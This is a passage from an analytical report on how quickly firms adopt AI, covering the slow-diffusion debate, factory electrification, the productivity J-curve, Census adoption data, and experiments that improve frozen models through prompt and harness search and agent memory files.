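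We can learn little from these examples about refunds, where a mistake costs the price of a kettle. For ordinary work, Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize how habits and routines slow adoption. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they added that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. These models reason at length before answering. The guide reports that GPT-5 then increased this use dramatically by choosing the model automatically, so a vendor can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption without waiting for users to change their habits.

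Other barriers are beyond a vendor's control. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, applies the economist Michael Kremer's idea that the most fragile or hardest-to-replace part of a process limits the speed of the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor say they repeatedly find that AI speeds up steps that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place. They compare AI's prospects with air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

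If they are right, a firm with a frozen model is limited by how fast the firm itself learns. Vendors now release new weights every few weeks, while the retailer can confirm at most 21 small improvements a year.

### Why people would stay in charge

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's good and bad effects occur when it is deployed, which gives people many chances to influence them. They distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves a given task, from power, which is how much change its surroundings allow it to make. For example, a more capable model would not raise the refund agent's £100 limit, because only the retailer can do that. They expect firms to keep such limits for commercial reasons, as makers of self-driving cars have generally done, and they want regulators to reinforce those reasons where necessary.

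Critch expects firms that keep people in the process to lose out to competitors, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect careless firms to lose out. Both views may be right, but for different kinds of work. Narayanan and Kapoor's view, like Boudry's reply to Hendrycks, is most convincing where customers can see the harm, as in a car crash.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader can accept their claim that adoption will be slow without accepting their claim that people will stay in control, or the reverse. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, agrees that AI will affect jobs slowly, but he thinks its use in cyberattacks and biological weapons could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. In their reply of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan grant that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They still prefer strengthening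 society's defences to such restrictions, partly because rivals can match a leading model within months. Their argument that organizations adapt slowly is therefore a reason to worry less about employment, but it does very little to reduce concern about misuse.

This view may also offer little reassurance about what happens inside AI companies. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* notes that *AI 2027* has superintelligence emerge in a laboratory in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on feedback between research and real-world use. If a laboratory can develop superintelligence without customers, slow adoption by customers won't delay it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. But they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems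 start to improve themselves.

### Dynamos in steam-age factories

The best-known precedent for slow adoption is the electrification of factories. Edison had a working electric lamp in 1879 and power stations in New York and London by 1881. But the economic historian Paul David (1990) points out that electricity supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in factories around 1900 and took roughly two more decades to reach half.

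A steam-powered factory had a single huge engine. History News Network describes how owners stacked several floors around it and used drive belts to run all the machines at the same speed. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which gained them almost nothing. The gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* explains that factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could be light, single-storey buildings with machines placed in the order the work required. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) found that energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same labour and capital. American manufacturing productivity accelerated only after the First World War, and David and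 Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) attributes that surge to the new kind of factory.

If the retailer adds an agent but has a supervisor approve its refunds twice a day, it has adopted the new technology without reorganizing the work around it, as some factories did when they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the belts that drove the machines.

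The history is better evidence that firms must redesign their work than that this will take decades. In a passage quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, David says electrification was slow because it was unprofitable to replace old factories that were still serviceable. A refund department has no such building to replace, and an engineer can change its prompts in an afternoon. Manufacturers also had to find out by experiment how to organize the new factories, and then hire and train workers differently, and this cause of delay does apply to office work. AI may shorten even this step because, unlike a dynamo, it can help write the new procedures.

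Electrification is also only one precedent. Krugman thinks it is a good one but gives equal weight to two others. The productivity boom from information technology in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early, and the great boom after the Second World War involved no radical new technology. So a slow start does not guarantee a large payoff. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, raises the opposite objection, that AI may not keep behaving like past technologies even if its effects are gradual at first.

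### The productivity J-curve

Adopting a technology can make a firm look less productive for a while, even if the adoption is going well. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017) use this to explain why productivity statistics can be weak even when a technology is impressive. The pattern is called the productivity J-curve, an analogy they credit to the economist Larry Summers.

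Suppose that before the retailer had an agent, 20 people settled 1,000 refund cases a day, or 50 each. It then hires four more people, who spend a year correcting policy documents, labelling old cases for tests and redesigning the approval queue. The department now has 24 people but still settles 1,000 cases a day, so its measured productivity falls by 17%, to about 42 cases each. The next year, the agent handles most cases and the department needs only ten people, so measured productivity rises to 100 cases each, not counting the vendor's fees.

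The first year's figure is too low because it leaves out the documents and tests the department produced. These are an asset, like a new machine, but accountants rarely record them as one. If the four people's work was worth as much as the 200 cases they could have settled, the department produced the equivalent of 1,200 cases with 24 people, or 50 each, the same as before. The later figure is too high because all the output is attributed to ten people, though some of it now comes from using the documents and tests. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

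A firm could use this explanation to excuse almost any disappointing result. If the four new employees had spent their year on documents that nobody used, measured productivity would have fallen by the same 17%. To use the J-curve as evidence, a firm would have to say in advance how long the dip should last. The rise also depends on how long the asset lasts. A factory with unit drive could use the same layout for decades, but the retailer may have to repair its prompts and tests whenever it changes models, and each repair could bring another small dip.

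### How far firms had got by 2026

The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used to produce goods or services. Goldschlag reports that use by that definition rose from 4.6% of firms at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. The reported share jumped when the Bureau then widened the question to any business function, and Poleg warns in *Firms using AI* against reading that jump as growth.

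*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that 22% expected to within six months. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share between 17% and 20% up to early May. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that it reached about 22% eight months after the 18% reading. Firms therefore adopted AI at roughly the level they had expected, but slightly later. They had also forecast their use accurately for the first half of 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). At that rate of increase, half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would use AI by about 2031, though adoption rarely follows a straight line.

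Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Your AI Reference's *Census data shows AI adoption gap between large and small U.S. firms* (2026) reports that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees use it, compared with under 20% of those with four or fewer. Adoption barely changed among firms with fewer than 20 workers. Because most firms are small, the national rate of 18% understates how many people work at firms that use AI. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raises the rate to 32%. Surveys of individuals give an even higher figure. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them presumably did so even though their employers hadn't adopted it.

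None of these figures shows whether a firm has adapted. A shop whose owner asked a chatbot to draft one advertisement counts the same as one that has rebuilt its refund department. McKinsey came closer in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) by asking about scale and results. Among firms with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. This could mean that many firms were in the dip of a J-curve, or that their agents were not very useful. The measure also misses changes in the size of the effect, since a firm whose gain grew from £1 million to £10 million would count as a "yes" in both years.

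Studies of software development can compare work done with work delivered. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan (September 2026) reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. A bottleneck could produce this gap. Let s be the share of the time needed for a release that goes on coding. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, the number of releases is multiplied by

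1 / (1 − s + s/2.8).

This equals 1.3 when s is about 0.36. With that share, even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only 56%, because reviews, tests and decisions about what to build would still take as long as before. The calculation uses the largest estimate of the increase in coding, and other explanations are possible. For example, developers may have written more code than each release needed.

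Some organizations have changed much faster. Anthropic (June 2026) says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company accepted into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. If that is accurate, a sizable company reorganized its main activity in about 15 months. But the figure is self-reported and measures who wrote the code, not how much more the company achieved. Anthropic is also an unusual adopter because its staff know the models better than anyone and can retrain a model that performs poorly.

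Claude's weights changed several times over those 15 months, so the rise came partly from better models and partly from better ways of using them. McKinsey's comparison has the same problem, since it covers a year that began around the release of GPT-5 and ended just before GPT-6. Single demonstrations can be just as hard to interpret. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from one prompt for about $900. In *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in Google's own account that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that the harness gave agents specialized roles. They could not tell whether the achievement came from a better model or from more work on the prompt.

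### Slow firms or missing learning

In December 2025, Patel rejected the view that adoption is modest because of a diffusion lag, calling it "cope for missing capabilities". Firms hire people all the time, he argued, and an AI as capable as a person would be easier to take on because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and absorb what the other AI workers had learned. Employers also can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones, but they could order another copy of an AI that had already proved itself. He borrowed a comparison from Byrnes, who observes that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy almost at once. Patel concluded that firms spend so little on AI, compared with the tens of trillions of dollars a year that knowledge workers earn, because the models can't yet do the work.

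The comparison with hiring is persuasive for work like the retailer's. The firm already has a place for a new refund clerk, with a manager, a rota and a rule about who is responsible for mistakes. An AI that learned the way a new clerk does could take that place without the firm having to reorganize. The comparison is less persuasive for regulated jobs. An experienced surgeon who moves to another country may wait years for a licence even if she is fully able to operate.

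Narayanan and Kapoor say that their framework predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it. This makes their view hard to test with adoption figures alone, because it predicts low adoption whatever the models can do. Patel's view is hard to test for a similar reason. As long as adoption is low, he can infer that some capability is missing, and he expects to keep finding new gaps as old ones are filled.

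A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggested a position between the two, that slow diffusion is a fair explanation when agents are good but not yet reliable enough to work alone. People have to check such agents, and deciding who checks what is an organizational problem that exists only because the model falls short. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the slow-firm view more completely, disputing both that advanced AI would spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits.

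The speed of adoption in programming fits both explanations. Patel can attribute it to the codebase, which supplies the memory that models otherwise lack, while Narayanan and Kapoor can attribute it to programmers having few regulations and being able to test the results immediately. Distinguishing the explanations requires cases in which they predict different things.

| Case | If slow organizations are the main obstacle | If missing on-the-job learning is the main obstacle |
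|---|---|---|
| New firms design themselves around a current model | They do much better than established firms with the same model | They run into much the same limits as established firms |
| Firms redesign their work while the model stays fixed | Large gains, even where much of the know-how is unwritten | Gains mostly where written records hold what a worker needs to know |
| Two kinds of work face similar rules, but only one leaves full records | AI spreads through both at a similar pace | AI spreads much faster through the one with records |
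| A model that learns on the job becomes available | Adoption still takes many years | Firms take it on about as fast as they hire people |

The second case would make a good experiment. A group of retailers could agree to keep one model for a year, and a randomly chosen half would get help redesigning their refund work. Better weights could not explain any difference between the two halves. The trial would have to end before the vendor retired the model, and with GPT-5 it would have ended with about four months to spare.

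For the last case, researchers need a way to tell whether a new model is better at learning or merely better from the start. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) presents a benchmark that tries to measure this. An agent answers repeated queries about an unfamiliar database, whose structure may change along the way, and the score reflects how much the agent improves with experience. A sharp rise in such scores would support Patel's explanation if firms with unchanged procedures then began to adopt AI much faster, and Narayanan and Kapoor's if adoption continued at half a percentage point a month.

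## How much performance rises while the weights stay fixed

Whether slow firms or weak models are holding AI back depends partly on how much performance a firm can get from a model it cannot retrain. Researchers can measure this by keeping the model constant and changing only the prompt or the harness. In the latest experiments of this kind, one model does much of the engineer's work by reading the results and rewriting the code around another model.

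### Searching for a better prompt

The retailer's engineers improve a prompt by reading failures, guessing at a cause and trying new wording. Automated prompt optimization has a program do this. *GEPA* (2025) describes one that runs the current prompt on a few tasks and scores the answers. A language model then reads the records of those runs, writes down what went wrong, and proposes a new prompt for the program to test. The program combines lessons from the Pareto frontier, the set of attempts that no other attempt beats across the board, rather than keeping only the prompt with the best average. It could merge a refund prompt that works well for breakages with another that works well for late parcels. GEPA beat the leading earlier optimizer by more than 10%, and by 12% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

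A later paper, *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that such gains depend heavily on the task. When GEPA was run on a small open model with frozen weights, accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.1% on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise formatting instructions, but went from 47.0% to 46.9% on AIME problems.

Their explanation starts from the fact that an optimizer sees only measured scores, which contain luck. Suppose it tries N prompts on one question and runs each prompt M times. If prompt n has a true success rate of pₙ, and p̄ is the average of these rates, the expected variance of the measured scores is

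(N−1)/N² × Σ pₙ(1−pₙ)/M + (1/N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)².

Scores vary partly because of random variation between runs and partly because of real differences between prompts. If random variation has a much larger effect, the optimizer mostly selects prompts that scored well by chance. Real differences had the larger effect on IFBench, while random variation did on AIME. Adding questions did not help on AIME, because a prompt that did better on one question often did worse on another, and the differences cancelled out.

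Gao and colleagues therefore trained on only the few questions where the prompts differed most. With just two questions from the 2024 competition, they found a prompt that raised accuracy on the 2025 problems from 47.0% to 54.0%. The prompt was an instruction to think aloud and include doubts and dead ends, whereas GEPA's prompt contained many geometry facts that suited particular training questions. But 54.0% was the best result from five selections of questions, and one of the others scored 45.0%, below the starting point. On IFBench, using fewer questions gave worse results than GEPA. The method also trains the weights of the model that writes the prompts, so only the model that answers the questions is frozen.

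Prompt search may help the strongest models less. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports no statistically significant gain in accuracy from structured prompt search on frontier reasoning models. On 190 hard questions, all six methods tied. The paper's explanation is that a better prompt can correct how a model approaches a task but cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. If this holds widely, the many teams that still write prompts by hand lose little accuracy by doing so.

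### Searching over the whole harness

A prompt is only one part of what a firm can change. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, extended the search to the harness code. The search works as follows:

1. The researchers start with a few existing harnesses and run each on a fixed group of tasks, called the search set. They save the code, the scores and a full record of every run in folders.
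2. A coding agent looks through the folders, much as a programmer would, for signs of why earlier versions failed.
3. The agent writes a new harness, which in these experiments was a single Python program.
4. Software checks that the program runs, tests it on the search set, and saves its code, scores and records in a new folder.
5. The agent starts again with one more version to learn from.

A typical search tested about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and took a few hours. The agent was Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.6.

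The agent needed the full records to find much better harnesses. In a text-classification experiment, the median harness scored 34.6% when the agent could see only earlier code and scores, 34.9% when it also had written summaries of the runs, and 50.0% when it had the full records. Husain and Shankar likewise advise human engineers to read the traces before deciding what to fix. In another experiment, the agent's first two candidates combined code repairs with a rewritten prompt, and both did worse than the original. The agent then separated the two kinds of change and eventually found its best version by making a safer addition to the existing code.

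The results below give the share of tasks each harness got right.

| Test | Simplest or weakest harness | Best rival harness | Harness found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification, three datasets | 27.4% | 40.9% | 48.6% |
| Text classification, nine datasets not used in the search | 67.0% | 70.2% | 73.1% |
| Olympiad-level mathematics, average of five models | 34.1% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
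| TerminalBench-2 with Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 81.8% | 76.4% |
| TerminalBench-2 with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 35.5% | 37.6% |

The classification and mathematics results come from questions that the agent never saw during the search. In the first row, nearly all the improvement over the simplest harness came from two of the three datasets. Accuracy rose from 7.0% to 45.0% at naming the criminal charge that fitted a case, and from 63.2% to 86.8% at naming a disease from its symptoms. On the third dataset, which asks what chemicals would produce a given molecule, accuracy rose only from 12.0% to 14.0%, and none of the rival harnesses exceeded 16.0%. In mathematics, the harness that the search found retrieved similar solved problems and beat the best standard retrieval method by less than a point.

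TerminalBench-2 has 89 difficult tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The same Opus 4.6 weights score from 58.0% to 81.8% on it, depending on the harness. The top score is doubtful because Lee and colleagues could not reproduce it from the published code. They also searched for harnesses and scored them on the same 89 tasks, so their own two results are probably too high. Their lead of 1.7 points over Terminus-KIRA, a strong harness built by hand, amounts to one or two tasks.

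The table also shows a limit to what a harness can do. Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, scored about 20 points lower in its best harness than Opus 4.6 did in its worst. In the three harnesses for which both models have scores, replacing Haiku with Opus added 30 to 41 points, while each model's best and worst harnesses were about 24 points apart. A firm that can afford the stronger model would gain more by switching to it than by redesigning the harness, though it can do both.

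In the classification experiment, Opus 4.6 wrote code for a weaker open model, and that code presumably passed on some of the stronger model's ability. A firm can buy this kind of help, but it differs from a model learning from its own work.

### An open model on legal tasks

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, applied the same search to legal work in *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness*. The frozen model is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the tasks come from a benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey. In each task, the agent receives a folder of contracts, emails and spreadsheets and must produce a document such as a due diligence memo. A second model then marks the document against a long list of criteria.

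In each round, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 copied the best harness so far and added one mechanism. A script then ran the new version three times on each of 24 development tasks and kept it only if its score rose by at least one point. The score was

share of criteria passed + 0.5 × share of tasks completed − 0.005 × millions of tokens used.

The last term stops a much more expensive harness from winning by a tiny margin. The one-point threshold is just above the roughly 0.8 points of chance variation that remain after three runs. A stricter threshold of three points had rejected real improvements of 1.5 to 1.8 points that could later add up.

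On 100 other tasks that the agent had not seen before, the share of criteria passed rose from 63.4% to 80.1%, and the share of tasks fully completed rose from 0% to 5.0%.

The two measures differ so much because a task counts as complete only if it passes every criterion, and tasks have 63 criteria on average. If each criterion had an independent 80.1% chance of passing, the chance of passing all 63 would be less than one in a million. A 50% chance of completing the task would require a pass rate of about 98.9% per criterion. Five tasks succeeded because mistakes cluster. Some documents were almost perfect, while others missed dozens of points.

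The rise in criteria passed is also better established than the rise in tasks completed. If the two harnesses were equally good at completing tasks, a split of five successes to none would still occur about 6% of the time. Hugging Face places the improved system between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, which complete 5.4% and 4.2% of tasks, but five successes are too few to support that ranking. If a law firm has a lawyer check and finish each memo, the share of criteria passed is the more useful measure, because a draft that passes 80% saves her more time than one that passes 63%. If nobody will check the memos, the completion rate matters more, because 95 of the 100 still fail at least one criterion.

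Most of the improvement came from file handling. The marker reads a document only if it has exactly the requested name and is in the right folder, and the agent often saved good work elsewhere. A mechanism that put documents where the marker would find them raised the score on the development tasks from 72.8% to 79.2%, the largest single jump. The agent also wrote long documents in pieces, but its file tool overwrote the earlier piece each time, so only the last one remained. Code that put the pieces back together raised the share of criteria met by one compliance manual from 46.5% to 92.1%.

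Part of the 16.7-point gain corrects a score that had understated what the model could do, since saving memos in the wrong folder does not show that a model is bad at law. A new employee who made the same mistake would need to be told only once. The lost pages are more serious, because a client would have received an unusable document. Hugging Face also ran the model in three general-purpose agent harnesses, which passed 45.4%, 23.2% and 3.5% of the criteria. They failed criteria largely because they timed out or produced no file of the right type. A retailer that tried only one of these harnesses might wrongly decide that the model was useless.

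### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports that the same model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to learn what the objects do and how to win by acting. They earn credit for completing levels and lose some of it if they use more actions than people needed.

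The two harnesses differ in what information they carry forward during a game. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but with the setting held equal, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 to about 80 points. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

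In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced a sixth as much output.

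These comparisons are good evidence that a frozen model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game as it plays, and does so far better when the harness preserves what it has already worked out. They don't show that a firm could add 37 points to its own agent, because the Standard harness takes away the retained reasoning that OpenAI trains its models to work with. A retailer can get this gain without any search by using OpenAI's recommended settings, if it doesn't already use them.

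Both figures also come from the same model and the same announcement, so they do not show progress over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. This 55-point rise came with a new model, so it is evidence for the value of new weights.

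OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims the model "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real work often lacks. Each game also stands alone, so the score does not measure whether playing one makes the model better at the next.

### When the gains disappear

Searches like these give an agent many attempts, and some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts alone. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a corrected version of the terminal tasks. They gave each method five attempts per task. One method made separate attempts with the original harness and kept the best answer. Another used the attempts to improve the harness over five rounds. The model had to judge its own work without the tasks' automatic tests. The table shows the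 average for three models.

| Method | Without automatic tests | With automatic tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five attempts, keeping the best | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| One attempt with the improved harness | 67.4% | 69.7% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to harness search, because a firm would pay for a harness search once but for five attempts on every future case. In live work, the retailer also has no automatic test to identify which of five refund decisions is right. But the first and last rows, which both use one attempt per task, hardly differ. Without the tests, GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Wang and colleagues also found that improvements carried over poorly to tasks outside the search.

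The same researchers had much better results with long games. Adapting the harness to each game beat repeated refinement with a fixed harness by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on another set of games. They think the method suits games because games are hard, unfamiliar and full of feedback. Refund work is not very hard and gives feedback slowly, so it may be more like the terminal tasks.

Gains on the tasks used for the search can also fail to carry over to other tasks. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), models built their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 and revised the code twice, without human help, based on the results from five games. After the second revision, the average score across 27 runs with different models and settings had risen by 8.4 points on those five games but only 2.8 points on twenty games not used in the revisions. The 95% interval for the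 second figure runs from −1.4 to 7.4, so the true average gain could be zero. Fifteen of the 27 harnesses improved on the unseen games and twelve got worse.

Part of the trouble was that the models never kept an old version, even when it was better. If Lehmann and Vahdati had used whichever of the three versions scored highest on the five games, the gain on unseen games would have been 4.5 points, with an interval of 0.8 to 8.7. They tried this rule only after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. Still, the larger gain supports the practice of Kang and colleagues, whose system keeps the current harness unless a new one passes set conditions. Better harnesses existed, because people who guided the design had already reached perfect scores on the public games with some of the same models.

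The prompt that scores best on a separate validation set may not score best on the final test. In one experiment in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), the prompt with the best validation score got 49.3% on the final test, while another that had not gone through validation got 52.0%, a difference of four answers on a 150-question test.

### Cost and ceilings

Each round of the legal search cost roughly $120 to $160, mostly for running the agent through long documents and marking the results. The 22 rounds that Hugging Face scored cost about $2,600 to $3,500, excluding the subscription for the agent that wrote the code. Because of this expense, the development set had only 24 tasks, and the search could fix only the faults that those tasks revealed. Refund cases are shorter and cheaper to mark. A retailer with 1,000 a day could easily justify a search, but a shop with 20 a day might spend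 more on the search than it saved.

Mistakes in the evaluation software can also produce misleading results. Hugging Face's script once promoted a harness that was worse on every measure, because it compared the new score with an old one calculated by a different formula. In another case, a model completed almost nothing at first because the software did not retry after a server error. Hugging Face could measure the model fairly after a one-line fix.

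Some failures remained however often the harness changed. On one tax task, every run missed about 30 of the 107 criteria, mostly because of shallow calculations and imprecise citations. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, reports that a harness with hand-made strategies raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The benchmark's official ranking excludes such harnesses because much of the intelligence in them comes from the people who designed them.

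Gains in percentage points also tend to shrink as the starting score rises. Kulin, Zhuravlev and colleagues (2026), in *From Monolithic to Modular*, optimized prompts for school mathematics problems on two older models. GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 52.7% to 83.5%, and GPT-4o-mini rose from 84.1% to 95.2%. GPT-4o-mini gained fewer points but eliminated about 70% of its errors, compared with 65% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A small gain in percentage points may therefore be worth a lot to a firm whose remaining errors are expensive.

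### Changing the harness or the weights

Few experiments compare harness changes with further training on the same task. *GEPA* reports that its prompt search improved scores faster than GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the weights, and finished with a higher score even though GRPO was given 24,000 attempts. But Gao and colleagues found no gain from GEPA on their mathematics problems, so this advantage can't be general.

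Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, made a comparison closer to the choice a firm faces. They gave models planning problems described in words, such as how to ship goods at the lowest cost, and asked for a program that solves each one. In the basic setup, the model writes one program and cannot correct it. Their simpler harness lets the model run the program, read the errors and fix them, up to ten times. With this harness, the score of a frozen model with 8 billion weights rose from 58.0% to 65.5%, which was higher than the scores of four models of similar size that other researchers had trained for such problems.

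The result shows that an inexpensive loop of testing and repair can rival specialized training. It does not show that training is pointless, because the specialized models had different training histories and the study did not equalize computation across methods. A cleaner experiment would fine-tune a copy of one model, then test the original and the copy with and without the harness. If the fine-tuned copy with the harness performed best, firms would have a reason to use both fine-tuning and a harness.

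The same study shows that a harness helps only when the model already has some ability. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, solved almost nothing with or without the harness. A 4-billion model gained 12.5 points, an 8-billion model gained 7.5, and the newest, with 27 billion, gained 6.0 from a starting score of 66.5%. One 14-billion model rose from 17.5% to 67.0%. A smaller model from the same family scored 58.0% without the harness, so the 14-billion model had probably been failing for some simple reason that the repair loop removed, much as the legal agent had been losing its files.

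### How much of a clerk's learning this covers

A new refund clerk spends part of her first weeks learning where things go, which record to check first and what a finished case looks like. The legal experiment reproduced this kind of learning rather well, without an engineer choosing each repair. That weakens Patel's argument that a firm's engineers can never attend to all the small tasks in a job, at least for recurring mistakes that a scoring system can detect. It also means that software may be adding code that no engineer has read.

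In the classification experiment, the model received examples one at a time with the correct answers, and its harness selected what to store. The model became much better at naming criminal charges without any change to its weights, as a clerk might learn to sort complaints by studying cases that a supervisor had already sorted. But the chemistry results barely changed, as one would expect if some skills need more than well-chosen examples. The ARC-AGI-3 games tested learning unfamiliar rules by trial and error, though only within a single game.

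In all of these experiments, someone had defined success beforehand. Harvey's benchmark needed about 63 criteria per task before the search could begin. The supervisor who noticed the cracked kettles had no such list. A search that scored refund decisions one at a time might never reveal that the lids came from the same factory, because the agent could handle every case correctly and still miss the pattern.

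The experiments also lasted only hours or days, and the tasks did not change while they ran, so they provide little evidence about the judgement a clerk builds up over a year, or about whether lessons from one month help with new problems in the next. None compared the system with a person who started at the same level and practised on the same cases. A retailer could run that comparison by giving an agent and a new clerk similar refund requests for six months, with customers' replies as the only feedback, and measuring how much each improved.

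## Whether a firm's lessons last and build on one another

A firm that relies on stored lessons needs them to last for months or years, and preferably to make later lessons easier to learn. But stored lessons deteriorate even while the model stays the same, and every year or so the vendor withdraws the model the firm wrote them for.

### How stored lessons go bad

The kitchenware retailer keeps its lessons in its instruction file, tools, control code, tests, and the memories of its staff. It also has a case library of past refund requests with the right decisions, which the harness retrieves as examples.

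Suppose the supplier fixes its lids in June, and an engineer adds a line telling the agent to ask for photographs again but forgets to delete the old line. The file now contains two contradictory rules, and the agent may follow either. The case library has the same problem, because last year's cracked kettles look just like this year's. *PACMI* (2026) points out that an outdated memory can remain highly relevant to a query, so a search will keep returning it. Deleting the old cases isn't always right, since a customer who bought her kettle in May still has the old lid. *PACMI* recommends tracking which notes depend on which others, and keeping outdated ones as history.

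A model may also fail to apply a correction it has been given. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information implicitly conflicts with an older memory. A model could identify a memory as outdated and still not apply the new information. Questions that assumed the old information was true also easily misled models, so a customer who writes "since you don't need a photo" might get the old rule. These problems grow with time. In *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), scores generally fell as the history an agent had to manage grew from a week to a quarter.

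If a retailer never deletes old rules from its agent's instruction file, the file becomes very long. Models have more trouble using information from the middle of a long context, and irrelevant text competes for their attention, according to *GenericAgent* (2026). A new rule about toasters could therefore make the agent slightly worse at following its rules about kettles.

Tools usually fail in a way that somebody notices. If the courier changes the format of its records, the lookup returns an error. An outdated test is more dangerous because it marks right answers as wrong, and engineers then reject good changes. Staff knowledge disappears as people leave. If a fifth of the refund staff leave each year, only about half of those who remember why the retailer adopted a rule will remain after three years. Staff who don't know the reason may be afraid to delete the rule, which is one way that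 instruction files fill up.

### When a model rewrites its own notes

The retailer might ask a model to tidy the file, but this can make the agent that uses it less accurate. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that worked on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps such as email, while a model rewrote the agent's entire notes after each step. By step 60 the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse.

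Their own system, ACE, avoids rewriting the whole file:

1. The agent attempts a task and marks which of its existing notes helped or misled it.
2. A second call to the model reads the record of the attempt and draws lessons from it.
3. A third call turns those lessons into a few short entries.
4. Ordinary software adds the entries to the file, counts how often each one has helped or done harm, and removes near-duplicates.

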